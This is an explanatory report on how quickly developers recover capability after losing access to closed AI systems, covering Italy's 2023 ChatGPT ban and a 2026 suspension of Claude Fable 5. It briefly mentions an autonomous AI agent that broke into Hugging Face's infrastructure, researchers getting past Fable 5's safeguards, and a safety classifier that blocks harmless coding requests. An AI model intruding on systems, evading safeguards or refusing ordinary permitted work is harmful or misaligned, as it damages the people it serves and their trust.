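# How quickly excluded developers regain capability when access to a closed AI system returns

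## What developers lose when an AI system is closed to them, and how recovery is measured

A closed AI system is one whose owner withholds the parts others would need to run or rebuild it. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are examples. Customers send requests over the internet to a model that stays under the company's control. Developers can lose this access if a government bans the service, as Italy's data regulator did with ChatGPT in 2023, or if the company cuts them off. They never had the other parts, such as weights, code or data, because the company kept them private from the start.

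An excluded developer is a person or organisation that builds AI systems, or builds with them, and has no access to a particular closed system. Access is restored when the developer gets back any part of that system, whether the whole service or only a published description of the method. How quickly the developer regains capability depends a good deal on which part returned.

### The parts of a system

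Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, divide an AI system into separable parts, or components, by following it from training to use. Training code, running on specialised chips, processes training data and produces the weights, which are billions of numbers that store what the model has learned. Running the finished model also requires chips, plus model code, which defines the structure that the weights fit into and turns an input into an output. The company builds a service around the model, with standing instructions that users often cannot see, safety filters and usage logs.

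Weights get most of the attention in policy debates. Together with the model code, they make a working model, but nobody can tell from them exactly which texts were used in training, or in what order. Companies seldom disclose this either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly assessment of how much AI companies disclose, reported an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque areas.

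Know-how is harder to define. It is the practical knowledge of how to make a component work that neither the paper nor the code contains. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how laboratories could protect their methods, contrasts know-how with weights, which a company can lock on a few servers, whereas its methods are in code, documents, conversations and employees' heads. As an indication of what methods are worth, the study reports that better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That figure covers methods in general, including published ones, so it does not measure how much an outsider loses through secrecy alone.

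Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, sort the knowledge missing from machine-learning papers into three kinds, borrowed from the sociologist Harry Collins:

- Relational knowledge is what authors skip because they assume readers know the earlier work. Related papers and their code usually supply it.
- Somatic knowledge is a practitioner's feel for the thing, which a newcomer acquires by running the code and watching what goes wrong.
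- Collective knowledge is the habit of a whole field, such as its standard ways of preparing data, and it only shows up when someone compares many implementations.

### What each form of access gives

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, lists six degrees of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted use, an API, downloadable weights and fully open. An API (application programming interface) lets a developer's own program send requests to the model. Four forms of access matter most for recovery, including one that is not on Solaiman's scale, the published method, since a laboratory can describe a system in a paper and release nothing else.

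| Form of access | What the developer receives | What the developer must still find |
|---|---|---|
| API | Answers from a model on someone else's machines, sometimes with limited further training | Every component, if the aim is to run or rebuild the model independently |
| Downloadable weights | The trained model, normally with code to run it | Chips to run it; for retraining from scratch, also data, training code and know-how |
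| Published method | A description of the design and the training | Code, data, chips and whatever the paper leaves out |
| Full release | Weights, data, training code and records of the training run | Chips, and people able to work with the material |

A model in the second row is open-weight, but that doesn't mean every developer can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a component being available and people being able to use it. For example, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, even at reduced numerical precision. The chips cost roughly $200,000, before servers and electricity. Through an API, the same model cost $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A small firm that has the weights of such a model may well keep paying for API access.

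Full releases exist, though they are rarer. The research institute Ai2 released its Olmo 3 models with the full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), training logs and a technical report, according to Interconnects' newsletter post *Olmo 3*. Ai2 holds that open weights are not enough without the data and the code, which is about right for anyone who wants to retrain a model but too strong for anyone who only wants to run one.

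### Using a system and building one

Use capability is the ability to get work done with a system that someone else runs or has trained. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, lost and regained it within a single investigation in July 2026. An autonomous agent had broken into its infrastructure, and the response team wanted AI help reconstructing the attack. Commey (2026) recounts in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the commercial APIs rejected the team's requests because they contained real attack commands. The team completed its analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own infrastructure. Nobody has measured how much the model contributed, but the team regained the ability to do the work without knowing how GLM 5.2 was made.

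Build capability is the ability to train, retrain or change a system of the same quality. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it with a small model in *Puro-2B*. Their group at Tsinghua University trained a two-billion-parameter model from scratch on consumer graphics cards. One run took about 14 days and $4,400 of computing, and the resulting model had a higher average score across 15 benchmarks than Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Because the group controlled the whole training pipeline, it could also change the order of the training data and follow the effect through later stages of training, which developers can't do with the weights alone.

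The bill covers only the training runs, not the earlier work of choosing the data and working out the recipe. A model this size also falls far short of the closed systems that developers miss most. A public recipe doesn't make rebuilding cheap, either. Luo and colleagues estimate that reproducing SmolLM3-3B, a slightly larger model with an open recipe, would cost $719,000.

### Measuring recovery

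Recovery lag is the time from a stated starting date until the developer reaches a stated level of capability. For a lifted ban, the starting date is the day access returned. For an open replication, in which independent developers rebuild a closed system and release the results, it is the day the owner first showed the closed system.

The measured lag depends heavily on the date from which it is counted. Suppose a government blocks a service on 1 March and lifts the block on 1 April, and developers' output is back at its old level on 8 April. The lag is 7 days, counted from the return of access. Counting from the start of the ban would give 38 days, but 31 of those would be the ban itself.

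Suppose a laboratory shows a new system in January, publishes the method in July and releases the code the following January, and outsiders match the system that March. Depending on the starting point, the lag is 14 months from the first showing, 8 from the paper or 2 from the code. Counting from the first showing includes the months when outsiders knew only that the system was possible, which is the position that a system like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, puts them in. But it also includes time when perhaps nobody was trying, so this lag is best treated as an upper limit on how long the work itself took. It should not be ranked with the lag after a ban, when people are returning to something they already knew how to do.

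For a loss followed by a return, there is also the question of how much came back. The recovery share answers it:

recovery share = (level now − lowest level) / (level before − lowest level)

A hypothetical team completed 80 tasks a week before a ban, fell to 60 during it and has since climbed to 76. Its recovery share is (76 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 16/20, or 80%. Its output is at 95% of the old level, but that figure mostly reflects the 60 tasks a week it could still complete during the ban.

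The recovery share has three weaknesses. First, it is nearly meaningless for small dips. If output fell only from 80 to 78 tasks a week, one task more or less would move the share by 50 percentage points. Second, it measures recovery against the old level. If developers who never lost access went from 80 to 90 tasks in the same weeks, a team back at 80 would count as 100% recovered despite still being behind them. Third, outsiders who never had a system have no earlier level to recover, so their replications have a lag and a comparison with the original but no recovery share.

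### Getting a system and using it well

Commey uses a mathematical model to examine when releasing weights does more good than withholding them. In the model, while a system stays restricted, each group of actors waits a random time *T* for an adequate substitute, which could come from its own development, a competitor's release, theft or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Each group has a constant chance per unit of time, λ, of getting a substitute, so the average wait is 1/λ. For the scattered defenders of computer systems, Commey sets λ at 0.70 a year, an average wait of about 1.43 years. This value is an illustrative assumption, and nobody has estimated it.

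If the owner releases the weights, a group gets the file at once but needs time to use it effectively. Commey adds this time as a second delay, ℓ, which runs from the release until the group can do something useful with the weights. The group has the capability once *T* or ℓ has passed, whichever happens first.

The second delay, ℓ, can determine which release policy does better. Commey varied it from zero to nine months for both defenders and sophisticated attackers, assuming that both groups received the weights on the same day. Immediate release with safeguards did better than giving selected defenders a head start only when defenders started using the weights sooner than the attackers did.

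The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3, its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on 16 July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later. It recommends at least 64 accelerator chips to run them, so a hospital or university department without such a cluster could do very little with the weights even after their release.

The delay also depends on whether a developer can work on the remaining tasks at the same time. If so, the delay is as long as the slowest task, but if each task has to wait for the one before, the times add up. For example, if chips take six months to arrive and integration takes two, the delay is six months for a team that can do the integration work while it waits for the chips and eight for a team that cannot.

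### Why prior knowledge might matter

Some developers should put returned access to use faster than others because they have more absorptive capacity. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related things, and that firms build it partly as a by-product of doing their own research. A firm that neglects a field early may be unable to enter it later. A team that kept training its own models while excluded should therefore gain more from released code than a team that waited.

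Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguish component knowledge, which concerns each part of a product, from architectural knowledge, which concerns how the parts work together. For example, someone who understands a room fan's motor and blades may still not know how to make a good portable fan. They also cite Xerox, which invented the core technology of plain-paper copiers but took almost eight years to answer rivals' smaller machines and lost half its market share in that time. Their subject is established firms facing a new design, so applying the idea to outsiders rebuilding a closed one goes beyond their claim. It does fit the training recipe that Luo and colleagues report, in which the low-precision arithmetic relies on a particular generation of chips and the averaging of checkpoints relies on a matching learning-rate schedule (the plan for how strongly each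 training step changes the model). A developer who had every part of the recipe but didn't know how the parts depend on each other could still get a poor model.

### Two expectations, and thin evidence

One expectation is that developers should regain capability within days of a service's return, because they keep their skills, projects and data while it is away. By the same reasoning, a released model should put outsiders level with insiders almost at once. A rival expectation is that developers must rebuild the know-how and data for each component after access returns, so recovery takes as long as the slowest component they need.

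The speed of recovery depends heavily on how hard the missing know-how is to reconstruct, and the evidence on that is mixed. Li and colleagues built an AI agent that reconstructs code from papers, using related papers' code and repeated test runs. On 40 recent papers, its versions came within about 10% of the official implementations' performance on average, so much of what papers omit can be recovered. But the agent could fail and try again, which is much harder when each attempt is a training run costing millions. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, held that distillation clearly helps Chinese AI companies follow American ones, but that other factors matter at least as much, including their own engineers' inventiveness. If so, access to a model's outputs is most useful to people who could already do a lot without it. It may also be that use capability follows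 access while build capability lags behind it, in which case each of the two expectations would be right about one kind of capability.

Few studies test any of this directly. Companies are as opaque about how people use their models after release as they are about training data, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, so outsiders rarely see who stopped working during a ban and who came back. Commey lists six inputs to his model that nobody has measured, including how long defenders take to obtain a legal substitute and then to turn it into working protection. Known replication lags look shorter than a typical attempt's would, because teams that give up mostly do not publish.

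Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as counts of published code, release dates and benchmark scores. A release date can show when the first outside team matched a closed system, but it is weak evidence of when an ordinary developer could do the same.

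## Italy's ChatGPT ban of 2023 and the return of developers' output

In the spring of 2023, developers in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks while developers in neighbouring countries kept it. GitHub, the largest platform for storing and sharing code, timestamps every public action, so economists could compare the two groups before and after the ban began. Three studies made this comparison, but their estimates of how much output fell differ, and only one follows developers after ChatGPT returned.

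### The block and the return

On 30 March, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of personal data for ChatGPT after a leak of users' data and chat queries (Liguori and Foco, 2023). The Garante announced the order on 31 March, and ChatGPT stayed available in Italy until OpenAI switched it off that evening, according to *ChatGPT banned over data privacy* (2023). This timing probably explains why some researchers date the ban to 31 March and others to 1 April.

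On 12 April the regulator published its terms for lifting the order. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet demands about transparency, people's rights over their data and the legal basis for training on it, according to the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the service was back on 28 April. ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency, described changes that gave people fuller information about data use and accessible ways to exercise their rights. None of these changes concerned what the chatbot could do, so developers came back to much the same tool.

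The block applied only to ChatGPT and did not affect other products built on OpenAI's models. In *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user wrote that the API and Microsoft's Bing still worked. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, also stayed available. Developers lost and regained access only to a hosted service, so the case is evidence only about use capability.

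### Comparing Italy with its neighbours

Output on GitHub varies for many reasons, such as holidays and deadlines, so comparing Italy before and during the ban would not isolate the effect of losing ChatGPT. All three studies therefore use difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group.

Suppose Italian developers made 100 code changes in the week before a ban and 97 in the week after it began, while a similar group in France went from 100 to 103. Italy's own figures show a fall of 3. But if Italy would otherwise have risen as France did, the ban cost 6:

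effect = (97 − 100) − (103 − 100) = −6

The same comparison can be written as a ratio. Italy's output is at 0.97 of its old level and France's is at 1.03, so the ratio is 0.97/1.03, or about 0.94. This means Italian output is about 6% lower than expected. A ratio of 1 would mean that the ban made no difference.

The comparison is valid only if the two groups' output would have moved in parallel without the ban. Researchers can check this assumption against earlier weeks, but not against the weeks of the ban, which included Easter.

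### Two days of missing releases

The earliest study is dated 20 April 2023, when the ban was still in force. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed 8,193 GitHub users from 27 March to 11 April. Of these users, 1,786 were in Italy and the rest were in Austria and France. They preferred to measure output by releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can install.

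Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two business days of the ban, 3 and 4 April, about half the sample average of 2.4%. Over the next three business days, the estimated drop was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The paper's abstract overstates the result by describing it as a fall of around 50% in the output of Italian developers. The fall was in releases, which are rare. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, and among them the shortfall amounts to roughly 12 fewer people publishing a release each day. Neither their total activity on GitHub nor the broader counts of code they submitted fell by a statistically significant amount. Users without an organisation showed no effect on any measure. A team can also put off a release for two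 days without writing any less code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that developers lost those two days finding ways around the block. If so, the quick rebound shows developers adapting to the ban. It can't show how quickly they recover once access returns, because it happened more than three weeks before access was restored.

### Beginners who did more without ChatGPT

The same economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered over 36,000 GitHub users and used Austria, France and Spain as the control group. They compared four workdays before the ban (27 to 30 March) with four after it began (3 to 6 April), stopping there to avoid Good Friday. Their main measure was whether a user did anything productive on GitHub on a given day, such as submitting code.

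On an average day, 23% of users produced any output. The ban raised that share by 0.6 percentage points, but the change was not statistically significant. However, Italian users became about 0.45 percentage points less likely to close issues (reports of bugs or requests for improvements), compared with an average of 1.4%.

The average masks differences by experience. Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The evidence for this improvement in quality is stronger than for the increase in output, which is significant only at the 10% level under the paper's own definition, though at the 5% level under one of the alternatives. The increase in output peaked two days into the ban and then shrank. Output showed no systematic change among users with older accounts, but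 they too closed fewer issues.

Kreitmeir and Raschky argue that beginners did better without ChatGPT because in 2023 it often gave wrong answers that sounded right, and beginners spent time on them. They cite a test of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were incorrect and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also allow that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction. On either explanation, "recovery" is an odd word for the effect of restoring beginners' access, since the tool had been slowing them down.

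### Output after access returned

Only Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the weeks after 28 April. They collected public activity for 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from 4 February to 26 May 2023, covering eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. They matched the Italian users with French and Portuguese users who had similar profiles and activity before the ban.

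Developers' output, measured as the number of projects started, code changes saved and changes proposed to other people's projects, was 6.4% lower than expected during the ban (a ratio of 0.936). In the four weeks after the ban was lifted, the ratio was 0.993, which is statistically indistinguishable from the old level. The margin of error runs from about 0.94 to 1.04, so a lingering loss of a few per cent is still possible. By these estimates, output recovered about 89% of the drop, but the drop was so small that a change of one standard error in the later ratio would move that share by 40 percentage points.

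The weekly estimates show the timing in more detail. Each compares Italian developers' output with its level in the last week before the ban, adjusted for the change in France and Portugal.

| Week | Output ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, week 1 | 0.921 | 0.032 |
| Ban, week 2 | 0.971 | 0.038 |
| Ban, week 3 | 0.993 | 0.039 |
| Ban, week 4 | 0.926 | 0.041 |
| After the lift, week 1 | 0.987 | 0.039 |
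| After the lift, week 2 | 0.980 | 0.041 |
| After the lift, week 3 | 1.006 | 0.045 |
| After the lift, week 4 | 1.058 | 0.049 |

Over the first three weeks of the ban, output fell by about 8% and then climbed to within 1% of its old level, with ChatGPT still blocked. It dropped again in the fourth week, which doesn't fit steady adaptation. A holiday may explain the drop, because that week included 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for the number of working days, but the adjustment would miss people who also took the Monday off for a long weekend. The drop may also be noise, since standard errors of about 0.04 make the second, third and fourth weeks hard to tell apart.

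In the first week after the ban ended, output was back to 0.987, close to normal. Recovery therefore took at most a week once access returned, though weekly data can't show how many days it took. Output had been just as close to normal in the third week of the ban, so it's unclear how much of the final rise came from getting ChatGPT back.

The size of the original loss is also a little uncertain. In each of the first two weeks of February, Italian output relative to the comparison countries was 6% to 7% higher than in the last week of March. Neither difference is significant on its own, but both raise the pre-ban average used to calculate the 6.4% loss. Measured against only the last week before the ban, the average loss over the four ban weeks is 4.7%.

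Bonabi and colleagues also divided users by how long they had been on GitHub. The newest quarter's output fell 15.2% during the ban and was still 8.5% below its old level afterward, while the most experienced quarter lost nothing. The paper presents this as a lasting disruption for novices, and it is the only sign in any of the three studies that recovery took longer than a week. However, the 8.5% drop is significant only at the 10% level, and the experience groups did not differ significantly from one another after the ban (p = 0.394), so the result justifies little more than studying beginners in other cases.

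Developers' use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4% during the ban, again significant only at the 10% level, and returned to normal afterwards. Knowledge sharing, which covers reviewing other people's code, reporting issues and joining discussions, did not change significantly during the ban but was 9.6% above its pre-ban level afterwards. Bonabi and colleagues attribute this increase to the return of ChatGPT, which they think freed up time for helping others. That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because Italian developers also had ChatGPT in the pre-ban period used for comparison. They may have been catching up on reviews they had put off. Much of the increase also comes from the third week after the ban ended, when knowledge sharing was 21% above its level just before the ban.

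### Why the studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the 2024 one to the length of the study period. They argue that software development runs in cycles of design, coding and testing, so four days are too few to show what developers lost. Their figures don't support this very well. When they cut off their data after the first week of the ban, the loss was 8.7%, larger than over the full four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall loss over almost the same days.

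The two studies' results differ partly because they measure output differently. Bonabi and colleagues would count a drop from six saved code changes in a day to five as a decline. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) would record no change, because they measure whether a developer was active at all. But they report similar findings when they count actions instead, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation.

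The studies also use different comparison countries and define "inexperienced" differently. Someone who joined GitHub in 2017 counts as less experienced in the 2024 study despite six years on the platform, whereas the novices in *Beyond Code* are the newest quarter of users. These groups could well react differently, but beginners produced output about 8% more often in one study and 15% less in the other, and the difference in definitions seems insufficient to explain that gap. Settling the question would require applying one study's method to the other's data.

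No study had data on which developers used ChatGPT before the ban. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and work, lists this among the limits of the 2024 paper, along with the shortness of the ban. The missing data affects the size of every estimate. If a third of Italian developers had been using ChatGPT, an average loss of 6.4% would mean a loss of about 19% for each of them and none for the rest.

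The disagreement matters less for the speed of recovery than it might seem. If Bonabi and colleagues are right, developers recovered from a loss of about 6% within a week of ChatGPT's return. If the 2024 paper is right, developers as a group had very little to regain.

### Workarounds and substitutes

Many Italians looked for ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's relative scale on the first working day of the ban. The increase faded over the next three days. Use of one type of connection to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9%. These figures cover everyone online in Italy, and nobody knows how many of the searchers were developers or how many reached ChatGPT. Many employers also forbid such tools on work machines.

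People also get around much longer bans. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries that prohibit it than in countries that allow it.

Leaks of this kind make the ban look milder than it was, because some people in the "banned" group still had the service. They also make the recovery harder to measure. A developer who got back into ChatGPT on 5 April had nothing left to regain on 28 April, so some of the apparent adaptation to the ban may have been developers regaining access early and unofficially.

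Bonabi and colleagues tried to account for workarounds by looking at the first week alone, reasoning that few people would have found one so soon. They judged the 8.7% loss in that week close enough to 6.4% to dismiss the problem. But spreading workarounds would also produce a loss that starts large and then shrinks, and the first week was hardly free of them, given that VPN searches peaked on its first working day.

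It is also unclear whether developers could replace ChatGPT with other tools during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues argue that Italian developers had no other general-purpose chatbot to turn to, since Google's Bard reached Europe only in July 2023 and Anthropic's Claude in May 2024. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote in 2024 that both were still accessible during the ban, but the launch dates suggest otherwise. Neither team examines Bing or OpenAI's API. In a separate test for Copilot, Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects written in other languages. They treat the two figures as similar, and given the margins of error they may be, but a smaller drop in the supported languages is what one would expect if some developers had switched to Copilot.

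### What a 2023 chatbot can predict about recovery today

ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it. Programmers used it by typing a question into a web page and copying the answer, so when access returned on 28 April, resuming took little more than logging in. Developers now hand whole tasks to agents that work inside their projects, and some have become very reluctant to work without them.

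METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, encountered this reluctance in an experiment that began in August 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. A growing share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR does not say how many declined, and its cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably also put some people off. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer compared working the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

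The missing developers and tasks made METR's results unreliable. The ten developers who had also taken part in an earlier study finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits finished an estimated 4% faster. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were the most likely to be missing. In the earlier study, from the first half of 2025, AI had made developers about 19% slower.

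A ban would therefore probably disrupt developers' work more today than it did in 2023, though it is difficult to say how much more. Developers who refuse to work without AI for $50 an hour show a strong preference for it, but their refusal doesn't show that they are unable to do the work without it. METR's participants also had to give up AI entirely for those tasks, whereas a developer who loses one company's service today can usually switch to a rival's or to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face's response team did with GLM 5.2.

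A bigger loss need not mean a slower recovery. If developers mainly postpone work until the service returns, output could even rise above its usual level for a few weeks while they clear the backlog. One of METR's participants finished none of the tasks for which AI was ruled out, and a whole team might do the same during a short ban. The systems built around the tools could slow recovery, because a team that has moved its agents, permissions and automated checks to another provider has to decide whether moving back is worth the trouble. Developers using ChatGPT through a web page in 2023 had no such decision to make. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a closer guide to this than the Italian ban, though it was also short. A ban of a year or more might wear down skills and habits that four weeks left intact, but this can't be tested with the Italian data.

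## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, developers around the world lost access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new flagship model, three days after its release, and regained it on 1 July. Unlike Italy's developers in 2023, many of them were already building the model into coding agents and their own software. The evidence also differs from the Italian case. It is mostly usage and spending figures from companies that route or track AI purchases, which show how much people used the model but not how much work they got done.

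### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

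Developers had almost no time to prepare. Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm Eastern time (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a message every minute, and he logged the first failure at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, for a set of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it on its own services the next day. Customers who bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.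 Access returned on different days, so a recovery lag counted from 1 July would be too long for anyone whose supplier restored the model later.

### What had changed

The model was the same, but Anthropic had added a newly trained safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

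Subscribers also faced limits. They could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, a deadline Anthropic later extended to 19 July, and were then to pay for it with usage credits. Willison (2026) linked the extension to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reported that Anthropic had originally set the limits because it was short of computing capacity. According to Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, the more expensive Max and Team Premium plans included the model at half of their limits from 20 July, while Pro and Team Standard subscribers still needed credits. These limits would probably have applied even without export controls.

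An occasional answer from Opus 4.8 is a small nuisance in a chat but a bigger problem for an agent that makes many requests in a row. Anthropic gave no figure for how often the classifier blocks harmless requests. If it blocked 5% of them, with each request equally at risk, a task of 20 requests would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ chance, or about 64%, of including at least one answer from the older model. A team running such an agent would need to record which model answered each request, or it could mistake Opus 4.8's errors for Fable 5's. It would also need to rerun its tests on debugging tasks and, if it used a subscription, budget for credits.

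### Three days of experience

Regaining access to the model, working at the old rate, and choosing to use the model again are three separate outcomes. Access returned on a known date. Productivity is harder to determine because none of the usage figures measure it, but the loss was probably small.

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. A developer who switched to Opus 4.8 on 13 June was therefore roughly back where they had been on 8 June. They could lose at most the work that the cut-off interrupted and whatever improvement Fable 5 had brought in three days. Even in Italy, where people lost a chatbot with few substitutes, the largest estimate of the average loss over the whole ban was about 6%.

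Developers also had little know-how to lose. They learn by practice which tasks they can leave to a model, how to word instructions for it and where it tends to go wrong. By the evening of 12 June, few outside Anthropic had more than half a week of such practice with Fable 5. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post on the suspension, reports that the research firm Forrester likewise judged the direct loss limited because companies had not yet integrated the model deeply. The case therefore can't show whether know-how fades while people are excluded. It is better evidence of whether developers return to a model they had barely begun to use.

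### OpenRouter during the suspension

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models from different companies. *Quantitative Analysis* used OpenRouter's daily data to calculate each company's share of prompt tokens, the text that developers send to models.

| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
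| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

The table only weakly supports the post's conclusion that GLM, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of what Anthropic lost. MiniMax's share fell by 4.3 percentage points between the second and last columns, more than Anthropic's 3.1, although no government had suspended MiniMax. Anthropic's drop is also measured from launch week, when developers were rushing to try Fable 5. Compared with the week before the launch, its share was down by 1.5 points. Its traffic had grown from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.63 trillion because the whole marketplace was expanding.

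Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) launched GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the suspension began (the post wrongly says one day). The model was strong at coding, and *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports that it ranked second only to Opus 4.8 on three benchmarks of tasks that take hours. It would have gained users even without the suspension.

The daily figures also support this conclusion. From 13 to 15 June, after Fable 5 was suspended and before GLM-5.2 was released, traffic to the older GLM-5.1 was between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, below its usual 63 billion. Two of those days were a weekend, but there is no sign of people switching to GLM. Its traffic jumped on 16 and 17 June, when GLM-5.2 launched. The starting share of zero is also misleading because it appears to leave out GLM-5.1, which already had nearly 2% of the traffic at 63 billion tokens a day. Some developers surely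 replaced Fable 5 with GLM-5.2, but these data can't show how many.

The blog post's data end on 29 June, before access returned. OhmyNews' *오픈AI와 구글의 굴욕, 미국은 앤트로픽만 남았다* (2026), a Korean article, put Anthropic at 13.3% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of July, with GLM 5.2 growing by around 30% a week. This share and the earlier 17.6% almost certainly have different bases, since the article's weekly total is over 45 trillion tokens, against 32 trillion in the blog post for the week before. The lower share therefore shouldn't be read as a further drop. Taken at face value, 13.3% of 45 trillion is about 6 trillion tokens, slightly more than Anthropic had in late June.

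Chinese models had also been gaining on OpenRouter since before Fable 5 existed. In the week of 7 to 13 September, they had more traffic than American models for the 20th week running, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), so their lead began in late April. OpenRouter gives only a partial view, since its rankings exclude everything that customers send directly to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as the investor Tunguz (2026) points out.

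### Did developers go back to Fable 5?

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a similar service called AI Gateway and publishes monthly figures. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that before the suspension, Fable 5 took only four days to reach 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Fable 5's daily volume returned almost exactly to its earlier level after the model came back, and that it accounted for 13.2% of all spending on the gateway in July.

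Use of Fable 5, measured by volume, recovered fully within a month, though Vercel doesn't give the number of days. The earlier level was a low baseline because the order interrupted the launch while use was still climbing, and nobody knows how high use would have been by July without the suspension.

Nine in ten of the teams using Fable 5 in July had never used it before. Vercel interprets this to mean that the work came back but the customers were different. That may be right, but the figure doesn't establish it, because newcomers could make up 90% of July's teams whether all or only some of the June teams returned. If 100 teams had tried the model in June and 1,000 used it in July, all 100 could have returned. If only 200 used it in July, just 20 of the original 100 had returned. Teams also had all of July to try the model, compared with less than four days in June, so a large majority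 of newcomers is to be expected. The figure is better evidence that new teams could adopt the model without earlier practice on it.

Ramp, which tracks American businesses' spending through its corporate cards and software, reported in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) that the share paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%. Of the businesses using platforms that serve open-weight and Chinese models, 93.2% also used Anthropic, which suggests that most added these models alongside Claude rather than replacing it. These figures don't show whether customers who stayed spent less. The Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) reported that the limits on Fable slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June, and that growth had since rebounded.

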